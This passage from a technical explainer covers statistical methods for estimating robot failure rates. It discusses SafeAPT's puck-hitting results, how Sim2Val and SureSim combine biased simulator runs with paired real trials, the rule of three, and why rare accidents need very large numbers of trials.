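In the hardware test, a robot arm had to hit an ice-hockey puck to a target 10 centimetres from a forbidden zone, without knowing the friction of the surface. Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment eight times with up to 15 shots each.

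| Method | Violations per experiment | Best reward before a violation (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.97 |
| Without learning from real safety scores | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| Policies from one simulated friction value | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| Direct search without a collection | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Varied simulation and real corrections both seem to matter. In simulated tests where an arm had to avoid forbidden regions, SafeAPT broke the limit about once in every three experiments of 20 trials each.

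### Adding simulated runs to a few real ones

Once a robot can run the new policy under supervision, the engineer may want to estimate its failure rate from fewer real trials. A simulator can help even if it is biased, provided that some trials take place in both worlds. The estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

where $f$ is a simulated result, $Y$ a real one, $N$ the number of simulated trials and $n$ the number of pairs. Suppose the quadruped collides in 2% of 10,000 simulated rooms. In 200 rooms that it crosses both ways, it collides in 3% of simulated runs and 6% of real ones. The correction is 3 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 5%. The real trials alone would have given 6%, but the simulator indicates that those 200 rooms were harder than average.

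Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by an adjustable weight. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,r^2\right)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If $r = 0.9$ and simulated runs are plentiful, the variance falls by 81%, as it would with five times as many real trials. If $r = 0.5$, it falls by 25%.

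Their method and SureSim, the one in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, produced these savings:

| Test | Method | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | Sim2Val | 0.995 | 83% (138 instead of 807) |
| Arm moving varied objects, single-task policy | SureSim | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Arm moving varied objects, general policy | SureSim | 0.59 | over 20% |
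| Same general policy, three easier starting positions | SureSim | −0.05 | none |
| Quadruped following speed commands | Sim2Val | 0.07 | almost none |

The car's simulator reconstructed scenes from recorded drives, which helps explain the high correlation. For the quadruped, Luo and colleagues trained a small model on some of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used up 40 or 50 of the 200 pairs. The variance fell by only 6%, about as much as it would have with 13 more real trials.

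The two methods also differ in the strength of their guarantees. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* points out that Sim2Val's confidence interval relies on an estimated variance, which may be too low when there are few trials. In a test with a known answer, adding simulated runs could make the interval less reliable. SureSim's betting calculation, of the same kind as Dejavu's, is valid for any number of trials. *PERRY* (2025) uses simulated data in off-policy evaluation to give confidence intervals for policies that have not yet acted.

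All of this concerns averages. Luo and colleagues also warn that their theory assumes randomly sampled trials, while test teams often focus on interesting or dangerous situations.

### The rule of three

An engineer often has nothing more than a clean record: $n$ independent real trials and no failures. By the sampling formula used earlier to check learned critics, the highest failure rate $p$ consistent with this record at 95% confidence satisfies

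$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the collision rate could still be about 3% after 100 crossings without a collision, and about 0.3% after 1,000. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples.

The trials have to be independent runs of one unchanged policy. SafeAPT's eight hardware experiments comprised up to 120 shots without a violation, but the arm changed policy from shot to shot, using earlier results to choose the next one. The shots therefore don't support the violation rate below 2.5% that 120 independent trials would suggest. If each experiment counts as one trial, up to 31% of such experiments could include a violation.

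Testing for rare accidents soon requires an impractical number of trials. To show that a quadruped seriously hurts someone in fewer than one crossing in a million, its maker would need 3 million crossings without an injury. At 20 seconds each, one robot running nonstop would take nearly two years, and a fleet of 100 would take a week. A single injury during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million crossings. If the policy changes at all, the maker has to start the count again unless it can reweight the old log.

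Reweighting does not reduce the number of runs needed to test for rare events. Suppose a run scores 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and the limit is one collision in 1,000 runs. With the clip and stake limits from Dejavu's experiments and an error probability of 5%, the test needs about 16,000 baseline runs even if none ends in a collision. Testing the candidate directly would take 3,000 runs but expose people to an unproven policy.

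Adding simulated runs does not remove the limit set by the number of real runs. If a real robot and its simulator both complete 300 paired crossings without a collision, the real robot may still collide in up to 1% of crossings because of something the simulator does not model. Another million simulated crossings would not change that figure.

A simulator can still help find failures that random trials would miss. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines results from a substitute that is easier to test with a few from the target system to predict which scenarios will cause failures, and uses the predictions to choose the next real test. The failures found this way show the engineer what to repair, but their share of the tests is not the failure rate in ordinary use, because the method picks difficult cases. To estimate the ordinary rate,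 the engineer would have to weight each result by the case's probability in ordinary use divided by its probability of being selected for the test.
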